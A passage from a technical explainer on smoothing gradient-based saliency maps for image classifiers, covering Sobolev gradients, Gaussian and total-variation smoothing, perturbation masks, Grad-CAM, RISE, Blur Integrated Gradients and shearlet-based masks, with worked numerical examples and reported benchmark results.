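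The expression in brackets is the Laplacian, $\Delta u$, which adds up how far the neighbours lie above the pixel. (A pixel in a photograph has four neighbours, so the Laplacian has four such terms.) Writing $I$ for the operation that leaves a map unchanged, the equations are $(I - \gamma\Delta)u = g$, and the Sobolev gradient is

$$u = (I - \gamma\Delta)^{-1} g.$$

The two-pixel network from earlier has the gradient $(5, -3)$ when its ReLU is on. With $\gamma = 2$, the equations are $3u_1 - 2u_2 = 5$ and $-2u_1 + 3u_2 = -3$, whose solution is $(1.8, 0.2)$. The average is still 1, but the difference between the pixels shrinks from 8 to 1.6.

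The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that a gradient points in the steepest direction for its own inner product. The two gradients of the two-pixel network illustrate this:

| Direction of the change | Rise in score per unit of ordinary size | Rise in score per unit of Sobolev size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, (5, −3) | 5.83 | 2.67 |
| Sobolev gradient, (1.8, 0.2) | 4.64 | 2.90 |

Both rows describe the same classifier with the same weights. The Sobolev gradient is the best direction if we penalize rough changes more than smooth ones, and otherwise the raw gradient is.

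Other measures make the map rougher. If we measure the size of a change by the largest change in any one pixel, the steepest direction for this network is $(1, -1)$. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compared such directions for a real network and found that this measure increases high frequencies.

*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) explains why the ordinary inner product isn't a neutral default. Treating a list of derivatives as a direction assumes a measure of distance, and that measure depends on the coordinates. If a classifier took red values from 0 to 1 and green values from 0 to 255, its raw gradient map would give red far more weight.

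The choice of inner product matters more for a saliency map than in the numerical problems where Sobolev gradients are common. Researchers solve those problems by taking many gradient descent steps, and a different inner product changes the path those steps follow. Sbalzarini, Schneider and Cardinale note in *Particle methods enable fast and simple approximation of Sobolev gradients* that it does not move the minimum. A saliency map shows a single gradient, so the choice of inner product directly changes the map.

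### Reversible, but not a surrogate's gradient

The smoothing can be undone exactly, since $g = u - \gamma\Delta u$. For the map $(1.8, 0.2)$, the Laplacian is $(-1.6, 1.6)$, and subtracting twice the Laplacian from the map recovers the raw gradient $(5, -3)$. Two classifiers with different raw gradients therefore always have different Sobolev gradients, whereas a Fourier cut-off can make their smoothed gradients identical. The reversal needs the signs and full magnitudes of the map's values, so it no longer works after the usual steps of taking absolute values and capping them.

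Undoing a Gaussian blur is much harder than undoing a Sobolev filter. Charpiat and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing has no matching inner product, because undoing it means running diffusion backwards, which is an ill-posed problem. On a finite pixel grid an inverse does exist, but it would magnify rounding errors enormously. For a row of pixels, undoing a Sobolev filter with $\gamma = 2$ magnifies errors by a factor of at most 9.

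The Sobolev map is the exact gradient of the original classifier under another inner product, but it is generally not the raw gradient of any surrogate. For example, the score $x_1^2/2$ has raw gradient $(x_1, 0)$ and Sobolev gradient $(0.6x_1,\ 0.4x_1)$. The second component of the Sobolev gradient changes with $x_1$ at a rate of 0.4, while the first does not change with $x_2$. These two rates would be equal if the map were a raw gradient.

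The filter also does not directly reduce input-space frequency. When the two-pixel network's ReLU switches on, the raw gradient jumps by $(4, -4)$ and the Sobolev gradient by $(0.8, -0.8)$. The jump shrinks only because it has opposite signs at neighbouring pixels. The sine classifier's gradient is equal at all four pixels, so it would flip as sharply as before.

### The same map as a compromise

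One can reach the same formula without mentioning inner products. Suppose we want a map $u$ that stays close to the raw gradient but has small differences between neighbours, and choose the one that minimises

$$\lVert u - g\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \nabla u\rVert^2.$$

Here $\nabla u$ is the list of differences between neighbouring map values, so $\lVert\nabla u\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. Setting the derivative with respect to each $u_i$ to zero gives $u - \gamma\Delta u = g$ again. For $g = (5, -3)$ and $\gamma = 2$, the raw gradient has an objective value of 128, all from roughness. The flat map $(1, 1)$ has a value of 32, all from its distance to $g$. The Sobolev gradient has the minimum value, 25.6.

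Charpiat and colleagues proved this equivalence for contours. They describe the choice of inner product as a prior assumption about which changes are plausible.

### The same map as a best guess

A Bayesian calculation turns that assumption into probabilities. Suppose that there is a true importance map $u$, and that the raw gradient equals $u$ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\eta^2$ at every pixel. Suppose also that before seeing the gradient, we expect the differences between neighbouring values of $u$ to follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\rho^2$. The probability of a map given the gradient is then proportional to

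$$e^{-\lVert u-g\rVert^2/2\eta^2}\; e^{-\lVert\nabla u\rVert^2/2\rho^2}.$$

The most probable map is the one with the smallest negative logarithm. Multiplying that logarithm by $2\eta^2$ gives the compromise formula, with

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta^2}{\rho^2}.$$

For a row of pixels, $\gamma = 2$ means the noise variance is twice the variance of a genuine difference between neighbours. In a two-dimensional picture, the differences around any square must add up to zero, so they can't all be independent. Well away from the borders, the same formula then implies that the differences have variance $\rho^2/2$ rather than $\rho^2$.

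This derivation requires much more than the inner-product derivation does, because it assumes that there is a smoother map we would rather know. The derivatives are exact, so "noise" can only mean a departure from that map. The two explanations of speckle disagree about whether such a map exists.

Pooling and strides also violate the assumption of equal, independent noise. In the earlier max-pooling example, the gradient differs from an even split by $+3/16$ at one pixel in each block and by $-1/16$ at the other three. These errors sum to zero within each block, so they aren't independent. They also grow with the incoming gradient, so their variance isn't equal across the image.

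The patch grid of a vision transformer is a worse fit. It repeats every 16 pixels, and a Sobolev filter with $\gamma = 2$ keeps 77% of a wave of that length. The filter treats the grid as mostly genuine because it varies slowly. If the strength of the signal and the noise were known at each frequency, the best linear filter would keep the fraction

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{signal} + \text{noise}}$$

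and could cut the grid's frequencies much harder than the ones between them. The Sobolev filter is the special case in which the noise is equally strong at all frequencies.

### What the filter does with γ = 2

In a long row of pixels, the Sobolev filter replaces each value with a weighted average. With $\gamma = 2$, the weight is 1/3 at the centre and halves with every step to either side, to 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. This is because the weight $h_n$ at $n$ pixels from the centre must satisfy $5h_n - 2h_{n-1} - 2h_{n+1} = 0$ everywhere except the centre, and a sequence that halves at each step does. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the filter leaves a constant map unchanged.

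An alternating map, $1, -1, 1, -1$, shrinks to

$$\tfrac13 - 2\left(\tfrac16 - \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{24} - \dots\right) = \tfrac19$$

of its height. More generally, the filter multiplies a wave of spatial frequency $k$ by $1/(1 + 4\gamma\sin^2\pi k)$. For slow waves this is nearly the same as a Gaussian blur of width $s = \sqrt{2\gamma}$, which is 2 pixels here. The two part company at higher frequencies:

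| The wave repeats every | 20 pixels | 10 pixels | 5 pixels | 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobolev filter, γ = 2 | 84% | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Gaussian blur, s = 2 | 82% | 45% | 4% | practically 0 |

The Sobolev filter therefore has a sharper peak and longer tails. It keeps 33% of an isolated dot's height, compared with 20% for the Gaussian, but it also keeps more random speckle, 43% compared with 38%. In the previous section, a Gaussian blur with $s = 4$ reduced the one-pixel leash from 10 to 1.0. The matching Sobolev filter, with $\gamma = 8$, reduces it to 1.7, which is still below the fur's value of 2. Random speckle in the picture keeps 10% of its height instead of 7%. The Sobolev filter is somewhat better at preserving thin details relative to speckle.

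Pixels at the border of the picture lack some neighbours. *Smoothing $\mathcal{L}^2$ gradients in iterative regularization* (2019) describes the standard ways to handle this. If the map must fall to zero just outside the picture, smoothing with $\gamma = 2$ halves the value of a constant map at the outermost pixel. Leaving out the differences that involve missing neighbours keeps a constant map constant.

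### Total variation and edges

Squaring the differences penalizes sharp edges heavily. A single jump of 10 adds 100 to the penalty, while ten steps of 1 add only 10 in total, so the Sobolev filter spreads edges out. Total variation instead sums the absolute differences. The penalty is then 10 whether the values rise from 0 to 10 in one jump or ten steps, so blurring the edge doesn't reduce it.

Put a step from 0 to 10 in the middle of a row of 40 pixels. The table shows three pixels on each side of the step. The last row minimises $\lVert u - g\rVert^2$ plus 4 times the total variation:

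| | | | Edge → | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gaussian blur, s = 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Sobolev filter, γ = 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

With the same weight of 4, total variation completely flattens an alternating pattern of ±4. An isolated dot in a row loses 4 in height, so a dot of height 3 disappears and one of height 10 drops to 6. In a typical gradient map, a few pixels far exceed the rest, so total variation could remove the faint speckle but leave the brightest dots.

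In Bayesian terms, total variation assumes that most neighbouring values are nearly equal but a few differ a lot, which suits a map with one importance value per object. The smoothed map is harder to compute, because the absolute value of a difference has no derivative where the difference is zero, and no fixed set of weights works for every map. The raw map can't be recovered from the smoothed one, because a pattern alternating between 1 and −1 and a pattern alternating between 2 and −2 both become flat.

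Researchers also use total variation to score finished maps. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) measures it at several scales to test smoothness. Total variation is a flawed measure of quality because a uniformly grey map gets a perfect score for every classifier.

### From image processing to feature visualization

The mathematician John Neuberger developed Sobolev gradients for solving differential equations. Charpiat and colleagues, and independently Sundaramoorthi and colleagues, brought them to computer vision to move outlines across images more coherently. In one application, Charpiat and colleagues faced a problem similar to speckle. They wanted to pull an outline towards a few marked landmarks, but the ordinary gradient consisted of isolated spikes at those points. A Sobolev gradient spread the pull along the whole outline.

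Calder, Mansouri and Yezzi (2010), in *Image Sharpening via Sobolev Gradient Flows*, applied the same inner product to images. In one dimension, their filter has weights proportional to $e^{-|x|/\sqrt\gamma}$, so $\sqrt\gamma$ sets how far a pixel's influence extends. They used the filter to diffuse images gradually, which preserves edges longer than ordinary diffusion, where every sharp edge blurs immediately. The process can also run backwards to sharpen an image. But a single pass of the filter, as one would use on a saliency map, immediately turns a jump into a slope.

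The method is still used in other fields. *Extreme flows* (2026) describes it in fluid dynamics as a low-pass filter whose cut-off depends on a chosen length. *Coloring the Noise* (2026), on sharpening low-resolution images, derives the filtered gradient as the best change within a limit on Sobolev size.

The idea reached neural networks through feature visualization, where researchers synthesise an image that strongly activates part of a network. Olah and colleagues describe how plain gradient steps produce noise and "nonsensical high-frequency patterns". Penalising high frequencies in the image helps, but it also discourages real edges. Their alternative was preconditioning, which changes the coordinates used for the steps.

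A two-pixel example shows how this works. For $\gamma = 2$, we can write the pixels as $x_1 = a + d/\sqrt5$ and $x_2 = a - d/\sqrt5$, where the 5 is $1 + 2\gamma$. A unit of $d$ then changes the pixels less than a unit of $a$. If the gradient is $(5, -3)$, the derivatives with respect to $a$ and $d$ are 2 and $8/\sqrt5$. A plain gradient step in these coordinates changes the pixels in proportion to $(3.6, 0.4)$, which is twice the Sobolev gradient.

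Olah and colleagues did this for whole images with Fourier waves, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs, a wave's height falls roughly as $1/k$. Scaling each wave by $1/k$ multiplies a plain gradient step by $1/k^2$, because the factor applies once in computing the derivative and again in converting the step back to pixels. The Sobolev filter falls off in much the same way at high frequencies, until the pixel grid's limit, but levels off at 1 at low frequencies. The match is only approximate in their experiments because they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each coordinate.

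The resulting pictures emerged faster and looked much better to them, though they warned that a fair comparison was difficult. They also couldn't tell whether preconditioning only sped up the search or steered it to different images. Preconditioning does not forbid high frequencies, which can still build up if the gradient keeps adding them.

Later work supports this. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised Fourier waves to find images that a model of brain responses predicted would activate a face-selective brain region. With independent colour channels, the optimiser still covered the face with fine texture. Starting at low resolution raised the target region's activation from 3.59 to 13.33 times the average of the other regions. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) takes a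 stricter approach by constraining the strength of each wave, so fine texture cannot keep growing.

The scaling is essential because an unscaled Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, apart from a constant factor, and so leaves the direction of a plain gradient step unchanged. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits the Fourier representation itself with suppressing high-frequency artefacts, but its formula is an unscaled inverse Fourier transform. Any suppression would have to come from the optimiser or from other parts of the procedure.

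### Baust and colleagues' experiments

Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, explicitly proposed the Sobolev filter for neural networks. They compared three ways to use a filter while synthesising an image step by step. The "fluid" scheme filters the gradient before each step, the "elastic" scheme filters the image after each step, and the "fluid-elastic" does both. Only the fluid scheme with a Sobolev filter follows the Sobolev gradient as derived above.

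The first test used VGG19 to synthesise images for ImageNet's "king crab" class, with 160 steps and 11-by-11-pixel filters. The Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian in all three schemes. The fluid scheme produced only fine detail, while the other two also produced coarse shapes, including people holding the crab, as in many of the training photographs. Tests with the "daisy" class on VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 showed a similar difference between the schemes.

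The comparison with the Gaussian was by eye, and it may not have been fair. Baust and colleagues matched the two filters by where their weights fall below 0.0001. Because a Sobolev filter has long, thin tails, matching it this way leaves it with only about two thirds of the Gaussian's spread. Some of the extra crispness could therefore come from weaker smoothing rather than the filter's shape.

Their numerical test used feature inversion, which adjusts an image until it produces the same activations in a chosen layer as a real photograph. They took one photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, reconstructed it from a deep layer of one network in 300 steps, and asked a second network to classify the result. The table shows how often the correct class came first, with the share in which it was among the top five in brackets:

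| Method | Reconstructed from VGG19, classified by DenseNet121 | Reconstructed from DenseNet121, classified by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% (65.7%) | 5.9% (14.4%) |
| Fluid, Sobolev filter | 43.5% (67.3%) | 4.5% (10.4%) |
| Fluid-elastic, Sobolev filter | 13.8% (30.6%) | 10.4% (21.6%) |

With 1,000 images, the differences between total variation and the fluid scheme on VGG19 could be due to chance. This supports Baust and colleagues' conclusion that the Sobolev filter is a convenient substitute on that network, since it needs only a convolution. On DenseNet121, total variation did somewhat better on the top-five measure. The fluid-elastic scheme was by far the worst on VGG19 and the best on DenseNet121, so the right amount of smoothing depended heavily on the network. The table has no Gaussian row, so it doesn't support the claim that Sobolev filters beat Gaussian ones.

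### No direct test on saliency maps

These experiments measure whether a synthesised picture is recognisable, not whether a smoothed gradient map is faithful to the classifier. No published experiment appears to have tested Sobolev gradients on attribution maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, presents only SmoothGrad and VarGrad in its section on removing noise from maps.

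The closest evidence comes from other filters. Muzellec and colleagues' Fourier cut-off raised insertion scores on ResNet50, and a Sobolev filter would remove much of the same fine detail, though less abruptly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that smoothing gradient × image and Integrated Gradients maps made them better at locating objects. It explains this without treating speckle as error. Gradient × image divides a ReLU network's class score among the pixels, apart from constant terms, so summing the map over a small window gives the contribution of any part of the network that depends only on that window. The positive and negative dots inside the window are parts of that sum. A Sobolev filter that leaves out differences with pixels beyond the image border also preserves the map's total, so this reasoning would apply to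 it if it were used after multiplying by the image.

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) comes closer to the inner-product derivation. It smooths a classifier's input gradient to build alterations that fool the classifier, using the photograph as a guide so that the alterations are smooth where the photograph is. The same guide could let a saliency map change sharply at the outline of a dog but not within its fur. However, the outline would then appear in the map whether or not the classifier used it.

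A direct test should compare each Sobolev filter with a Gaussian of width $s = \sqrt{2\gamma}$, so that neither gains an advantage by smoothing less. It should not use the reported score to choose $\gamma$.

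## Smooth masks and blurred reference images

A Sobolev filter smooths a gradient after the network has produced it. Mask methods instead search for a region of the image that the classification depends on, and they can require that region to be smooth. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, blurred part of a photograph, measured how far the class probability fell, and adjusted the blurred part until blurring a small region caused a large fall. The result is a mask with a value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and 0 applies the full blur, with a width of $s = 10$ pixels.

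### Why an unconstrained mask scatters

The simplest version of the search minimises

$$P_c(x_m) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i),$$

where $x_m$ is the masked image and $P_c$ is the probability of the class. The second term is a charge for every deleted pixel. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In their preservation game, the mask keeps as little of the image as possible while the probability stays high.

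With only these two terms, the search tends to find scattered pixels instead of objects. For example, if four pixels have the gradient $(5, -3, 5, -3)$ and deleting a pixel lowers its value by 0.1, then deleting all four lowers the class score by 0.4, while deleting only the first and third lowers it by 1.0. The scattered mask lowers the score more and covers half the area.

The advantage grows with the size of the image. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If deleting each one changed the score by the same small amount $c$, up or down at random, deleting them all would typically change the score by about $224c$, because most of the effects would cancel. Deleting only the half whose deletion lowers the score would lower it by about $25{,}000c$. Adversarial examples similarly combine many tiny changes that all move the score in the same direction.

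Fong and Vedaldi saw such masks in practice. One put fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another was meant to delete a pole but put sharp marks in the sky. The settings they list for both include a smoothness penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent the artefacts. They found that replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise caused more artefacts than blurring did, because those replacements can create sharp contrasts.

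### Mask size, smoothness and random shifts

Their full objective is

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{i \sim j} |m_i - m_j|^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[P_c(x_{m,\tau})\big],$$

where $i \sim j$ runs over neighbouring cells of the mask and $\tau$ is a random shift between the mask and the image. The mask itself is only 28 by 28. The method enlarges it eight times and blurs it with $s = 5$, so each mask value controls a soft patch of the photograph and cannot pick out single pixels.

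The usual settings are $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$. As the formula is written, deleting all 784 cells adds only 0.08 to the size penalty. Each sharp border between a deleted cell and a kept one adds 0.01 to the smoothness penalty, as much as the size penalty for deleting a hundred cells. An isolated deleted cell has four such borders, so it adds 0.0401 to the two penalties combined. Since the probability can fall by at most 1, deleting more than 24 isolated cells can never lower the objective. With these settings, the smoothness penalty affects the shape of the mask far more than the size penalty does.

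Fong and Vedaldi call the second term total variation, but the name is accurate only when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 3$, an edge spread over four equal steps is penalised a sixteenth as much as a single jump of the same height. The penalty therefore favours soft-edged blobs, more strongly than the squared differences of a Sobolev filter do.

The random shifts of up to three pixels penalise masks that only work in one exact position. In the four-pixel example, shifting the scattered mask by one pixel makes it delete the second and fourth pixels, which raises the score by 0.6. Averaged over the two positions, the mask lowers the score by 0.2. It now has half the effect of deleting all four pixels, for half the area, so it no longer has an advantage.

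To check that the masks were not adversarial, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, converted them to black and white, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The simplified masks still lowered the class probability quickly, whether the deleted region was replaced with blur, grey or noise. A finely tuned pattern would probably have lost its effect after these changes.

The masks also showed that the classifier sometimes relied on unexpected objects. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask deleted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar did. But the method often missed very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and smoothness terms. In a pointing test on photographs of everyday scenes, the masks hit the right object 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the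 raw gradient and 27.9% for always pointing at the centre.

### Extremal perturbations

The three terms of the 2017 objective measure class probability, deleted cells and rough edges. These are in different units, so there is no natural way to weight them against each other. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this trade-off. They fix the fraction $a$ of the image that the mask must keep, allow only smooth masks, and find the one that gives the highest class score.

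To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and compare them with a list that has the right number of zeros and ones. Suppose a mask must keep half of four pixels and its values are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Sorted, they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The sum of squared differences is 0.22. A large weight on this sum pushes the values towards zero or one and controls how many there are of each, but not where they go.

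For smoothness, Fong and colleagues start from a coarse mask and spread each value over its surroundings. An ordinary blur would make small regions fade, so they take the largest of the weighted neighbours instead of the sum:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, weights (¼, ½, ¼) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Maximum, weights (½, 1, ½) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

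The maximum keeps the centre at 1. The resulting mask provably never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the weights do, so the search can produce only smooth masks, whatever the classifier.

Fong and colleagues repeat the search for several mask areas. The extremal perturbation is the smallest mask whose score is at least that of the untouched photograph. They conclude that no smaller mask would do as well, but this holds only among their smooth masks, and only if the search found the best mask for each area. A scattered mask might reach the same score with far fewer pixels, so the extremal perturbation may not be the smallest set of pixels that suffices.

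Up to that size, the score almost always rose with the area, in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The masks also did well in pointing tests on two standard photo collections, VOC and COCO (percentages of hits):

| | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Raw gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
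| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Since the masks are nearly black and white, they have no single brightest point. For this test, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum, using a blur width of 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel image. The three methods that clearly beat the raw gradient in this table all produce coarse, smooth maps.

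### Coarse grids as hidden smoothing

Grad-CAM and RISE have no smoothness penalty, but both work on a coarse grid. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, whose output in ResNet50 is a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 photograph. Enlarging the map stretches 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels. Grad-CAM also averages each feature's gradient over the grid, which removes more variation. If that gradient alternated between 5 and −3, only the average of 1 would remain, and the shape of the map would come entirely from where the feature was active. To recover detail, Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse map with a pixel-level gradient map.

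RISE also starts from 7 by 7 grids. Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell on or off at random, enlarge the grid by interpolation, shift it by a random amount and multiply the photograph by it. They do this 4,000 times for VGG16 and 8,000 times for ResNet50, then add up the masks, weighting each by the class probability it produced. They chose coarse masks partly because masking pixels independently could cause adversarial effects and because fewer cells need fewer samples.

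For a linear classifier, with enough masks and away from the borders, the RISE map is approximately the gradient multiplied by the image and then blurred with a width of about $s = 20$ pixels, plus a constant. This blur reduces a wave that repeats every 100 pixels to less than half its height and nearly removes one that repeats every 20 pixels. Real classifiers are not linear, but their RISE maps are still sums of the same soft masks, so they cannot contain finer detail than the masks do.

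RISE maps are smooth, but Petsiuk and colleagues themselves show noisy examples, which they attribute to the limited number of masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, is therefore only partly right to credit the soft masks with making the maps "smooth, noise-free". The sampling error is also a sum of soft masks, so it looks like faint blobs rather than speckle and is harder to recognise as error.

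An older method slides a grey or black square over the photograph and records how far the probability falls at each position. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested it on a picture of a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background. As the square grew, the highlighted region spread well beyond the ball. With the ball enlarged to 84 pixels, squares of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering such a small part of the ball hardly affected the classifier. The size of the highlighted region therefore depended on the square's size as well as on the object.

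### Integrating from a blurred image

A blurred copy of the photograph can also serve as the reference image in Integrated Gradients. Because that method multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the photograph and the reference, a black reference gives black pixels no importance, even if the classifier relies on their darkness. A reference of random noise avoids this but can introduce patterns that are not in the photograph.

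Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, proposed Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a completely blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. If $x^{(s)}$ is the image blurred with width $s$, the importance of pixel $i$ is

$$\int_{s_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x^{(s)}\big)\,\frac{d x_i^{(s)}}{ds}\,ds.$$

At each stage, the formula multiplies the classifier's sensitivity to the pixel by how much the pixel is changing. The values add up to the difference in class probability between the sharp image and the blurred one.

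A three-pixel classifier that looks for a dark dot on a bright background shows the benefit. Let its output be $x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ and the image $(1, 0, 1)$, so the output is 2. A complete blur turns every pixel into 2/3, for which the output is 0:

| | Left | Dark dot | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |

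Both rows add up to 2, but only the second gives the dot any credit.

The method can miss evidence in flat regions. As the blur changes, a pixel's value changes at the rate $s\,\Delta x^{(s)}$, where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian from the Sobolev filter. This rate is zero wherever the blurred image is flat, so if a classifier recognised snow only by its brightness, an evenly white photograph would get a blank map. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards shape, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients is biased towards colour. The formula also does not filter the gradient, so speckle can still enter at every stage, especially when the image is nearly sharp.

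One can also see at which blur width the importance accumulates. For a steel arch bridge, most of it accumulated between $s = 6$ and $s = 3$, and for a Maltese dog, between $s = 3$ and $s = 0$. Xu and colleagues suggest that the classifier recognises bridges by their overall form but needs fine detail to tell dog breeds apart.

They also argue that blurring only removes structure, citing a theorem that the Gaussian is the only blur of its kind that never strengthens a local peak or dip in brightness. But a classifier can still detect something in a blurred picture that it doesn't detect in the sharp one. When blurred pictures of lemons were gradually sharpened, the last wrong label was most often "ping-pong ball". Over 100 classes, the average distance between the last wrong label and the right one in a standard tree of word meanings was 8.59, somewhat closer than the 9.17 with a noise reference.

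Blur Integrated Gradients located objects only slightly better than ordinary Integrated Gradients. In a 2020 test on 9,684 ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.738 for ranking pixels inside the object's box above those outside it. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.710 with a black reference and 0.729 with black and white references combined. Grad-CAM scored 0.742.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) found no clear advantage for Blur Integrated Gradients over ordinary Integrated Gradients on six current networks, half of them vision transformers. Blur Integrated Gradients had the better insertion score on three networks and the better deletion score on three. On both scores, it beat SmoothGrad on all six networks but did worse than IDGI, a variant that weights pixels by their squared gradients. It also needed much more computation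 per step than ordinary Integrated Gradients, because every step requires a Gaussian blur as well as a gradient.

### Masks on wavelets and shearlets

A smooth mask keeps or removes a whole patch at once, so it cannot separate a harp from the child playing it where the two overlap. A mask over wavelet coefficients can separate them because it can keep an edge while discarding the texture beside it. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values 0.9 and 0.1, it could keep the contrast between them and drop their average brightness.

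Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, introduced CartoonX, which looks for a small set of wavelet coefficients that preserves the classifier's output when random noise replaces the rest. A few coefficients can redraw broad areas and their outlines, so the result looks like a simplified drawing without any smoothness penalty. Kolek and colleagues describe choosing between pixels and wavelets as choosing which question to answer: which dots are enough to preserve the output, or which piecewise smooth drawing is.

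They chose noise over a network that fills in plausible content, because such a network could hide what the classifier needs. If the network always added a car next to a traffic light, the mask could leave out the car even though the classifier relied on it.

One wavelet coefficient can cover a large area, so CartoonX often leaves blurry patches that are hard to interpret. ShearletX, introduced in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022), adds a penalty on the brightness of the finished picture and replaces wavelets with shearlets. Shearlets are long, thin and tilted at many angles, so it takes fewer of them to represent an edge. For a 256 by 256 image, ShearletX's mask has about 3.2 million entries. One explanation took 54 seconds, compared with 12 for a smooth mask and 0.13 for Grad-CAM.

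Removing the smoothness constraint brings back the risk of adversarial masks. In one example from Kolek and colleagues, the pixels kept by an unconstrained mask on a photograph of a barn formed a second barn that wasn't in the original. To measure this effect, they defined a hallucination score, the number of edge pixels that appear only in the masked image divided by the number in the original. If the original has 1,000 edge pixels and the mask adds 200, the score is 0.2.

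Masking shearlet coefficients provably cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image. Edges are where the coefficients shrink slowly as the scale gets finer, and multiplying coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1 cannot make them shrink more slowly. The proof does not carry over fully to pixels. With the simplest wavelet, deleting the finest coefficients of the ramp 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 gives 0.17, 0.17, 0.83, 0.83, which has a sharp step in the middle.

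ShearletX invented few edges when tested on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18. Its hallucination score was slightly above that of smooth masks, which scored almost zero, while unconstrained pixel masks scored extremely high. ShearletX also preserved more of the class probability for the amount of image information it kept. A low hallucination score is necessary for a good explanation but is weak evidence of one by itself, since a blank picture would score zero.

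### How far the prior sets the shape

Total variation is still used for masks. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network to produce a mask that preserves ResNet18's prediction and internal activations. Their objective penalises the mask's area, its total variation (with $\beta = 1$) and any values between 0 and 1. It also requires the prediction to stay the same when random content replaces the background. The mask for a photograph of an otter kept only about 2% of the pixels, mostly on the face and fur.

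For a black-and-white mask, total variation is the length of the border. A square of 20 by 20 pixels has a border of 80, while 400 isolated pixels have a total border of 1,600, so the penalty removes speckle. It also discourages thin objects. A leash one pixel wide and 200 long has a border of 402, about seven times that of a square with nearly the same area.

Suhail and colleagues show that the mask depends heavily on the penalty weights. With heavy penalties on area and total variation, the mask covered only a small patch of a dog. At another setting it included the leash, which they interpret as a sign that the classifier associates dogs with leashes. With weaker penalties it covered more of the dog and some background, and finally the whole dog. These are individual examples without a numerical test, but they show that a mask's size, or the absence of a leash from it, may reflect the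 penalty weights rather than what the classifier uses.

Bansal and colleagues measured the same problem for the 2017 masks. On an ordinary ResNet50, applying a wider blur to the photograph made the masks more scattered. Changing the number of search steps affected the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the random starting point did, but some of their runs had only 10 steps and had probably not finished. Fong and Vedaldi's standard starting point is a circle in the centre of the picture, just large enough to remove 99% of the class probability. This is itself a strong assumption, and ImageNet objects are often in the centre.

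The classifier still influences where the mask goes. When Fong and colleagues replaced VGG16's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, the extremal masks changed markedly but stayed smooth, because the method only allows smooth masks. A mask's position is therefore evidence about the classifier, but its soft outline would look much the same for an untrained network.

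## Training networks to have smoother gradients

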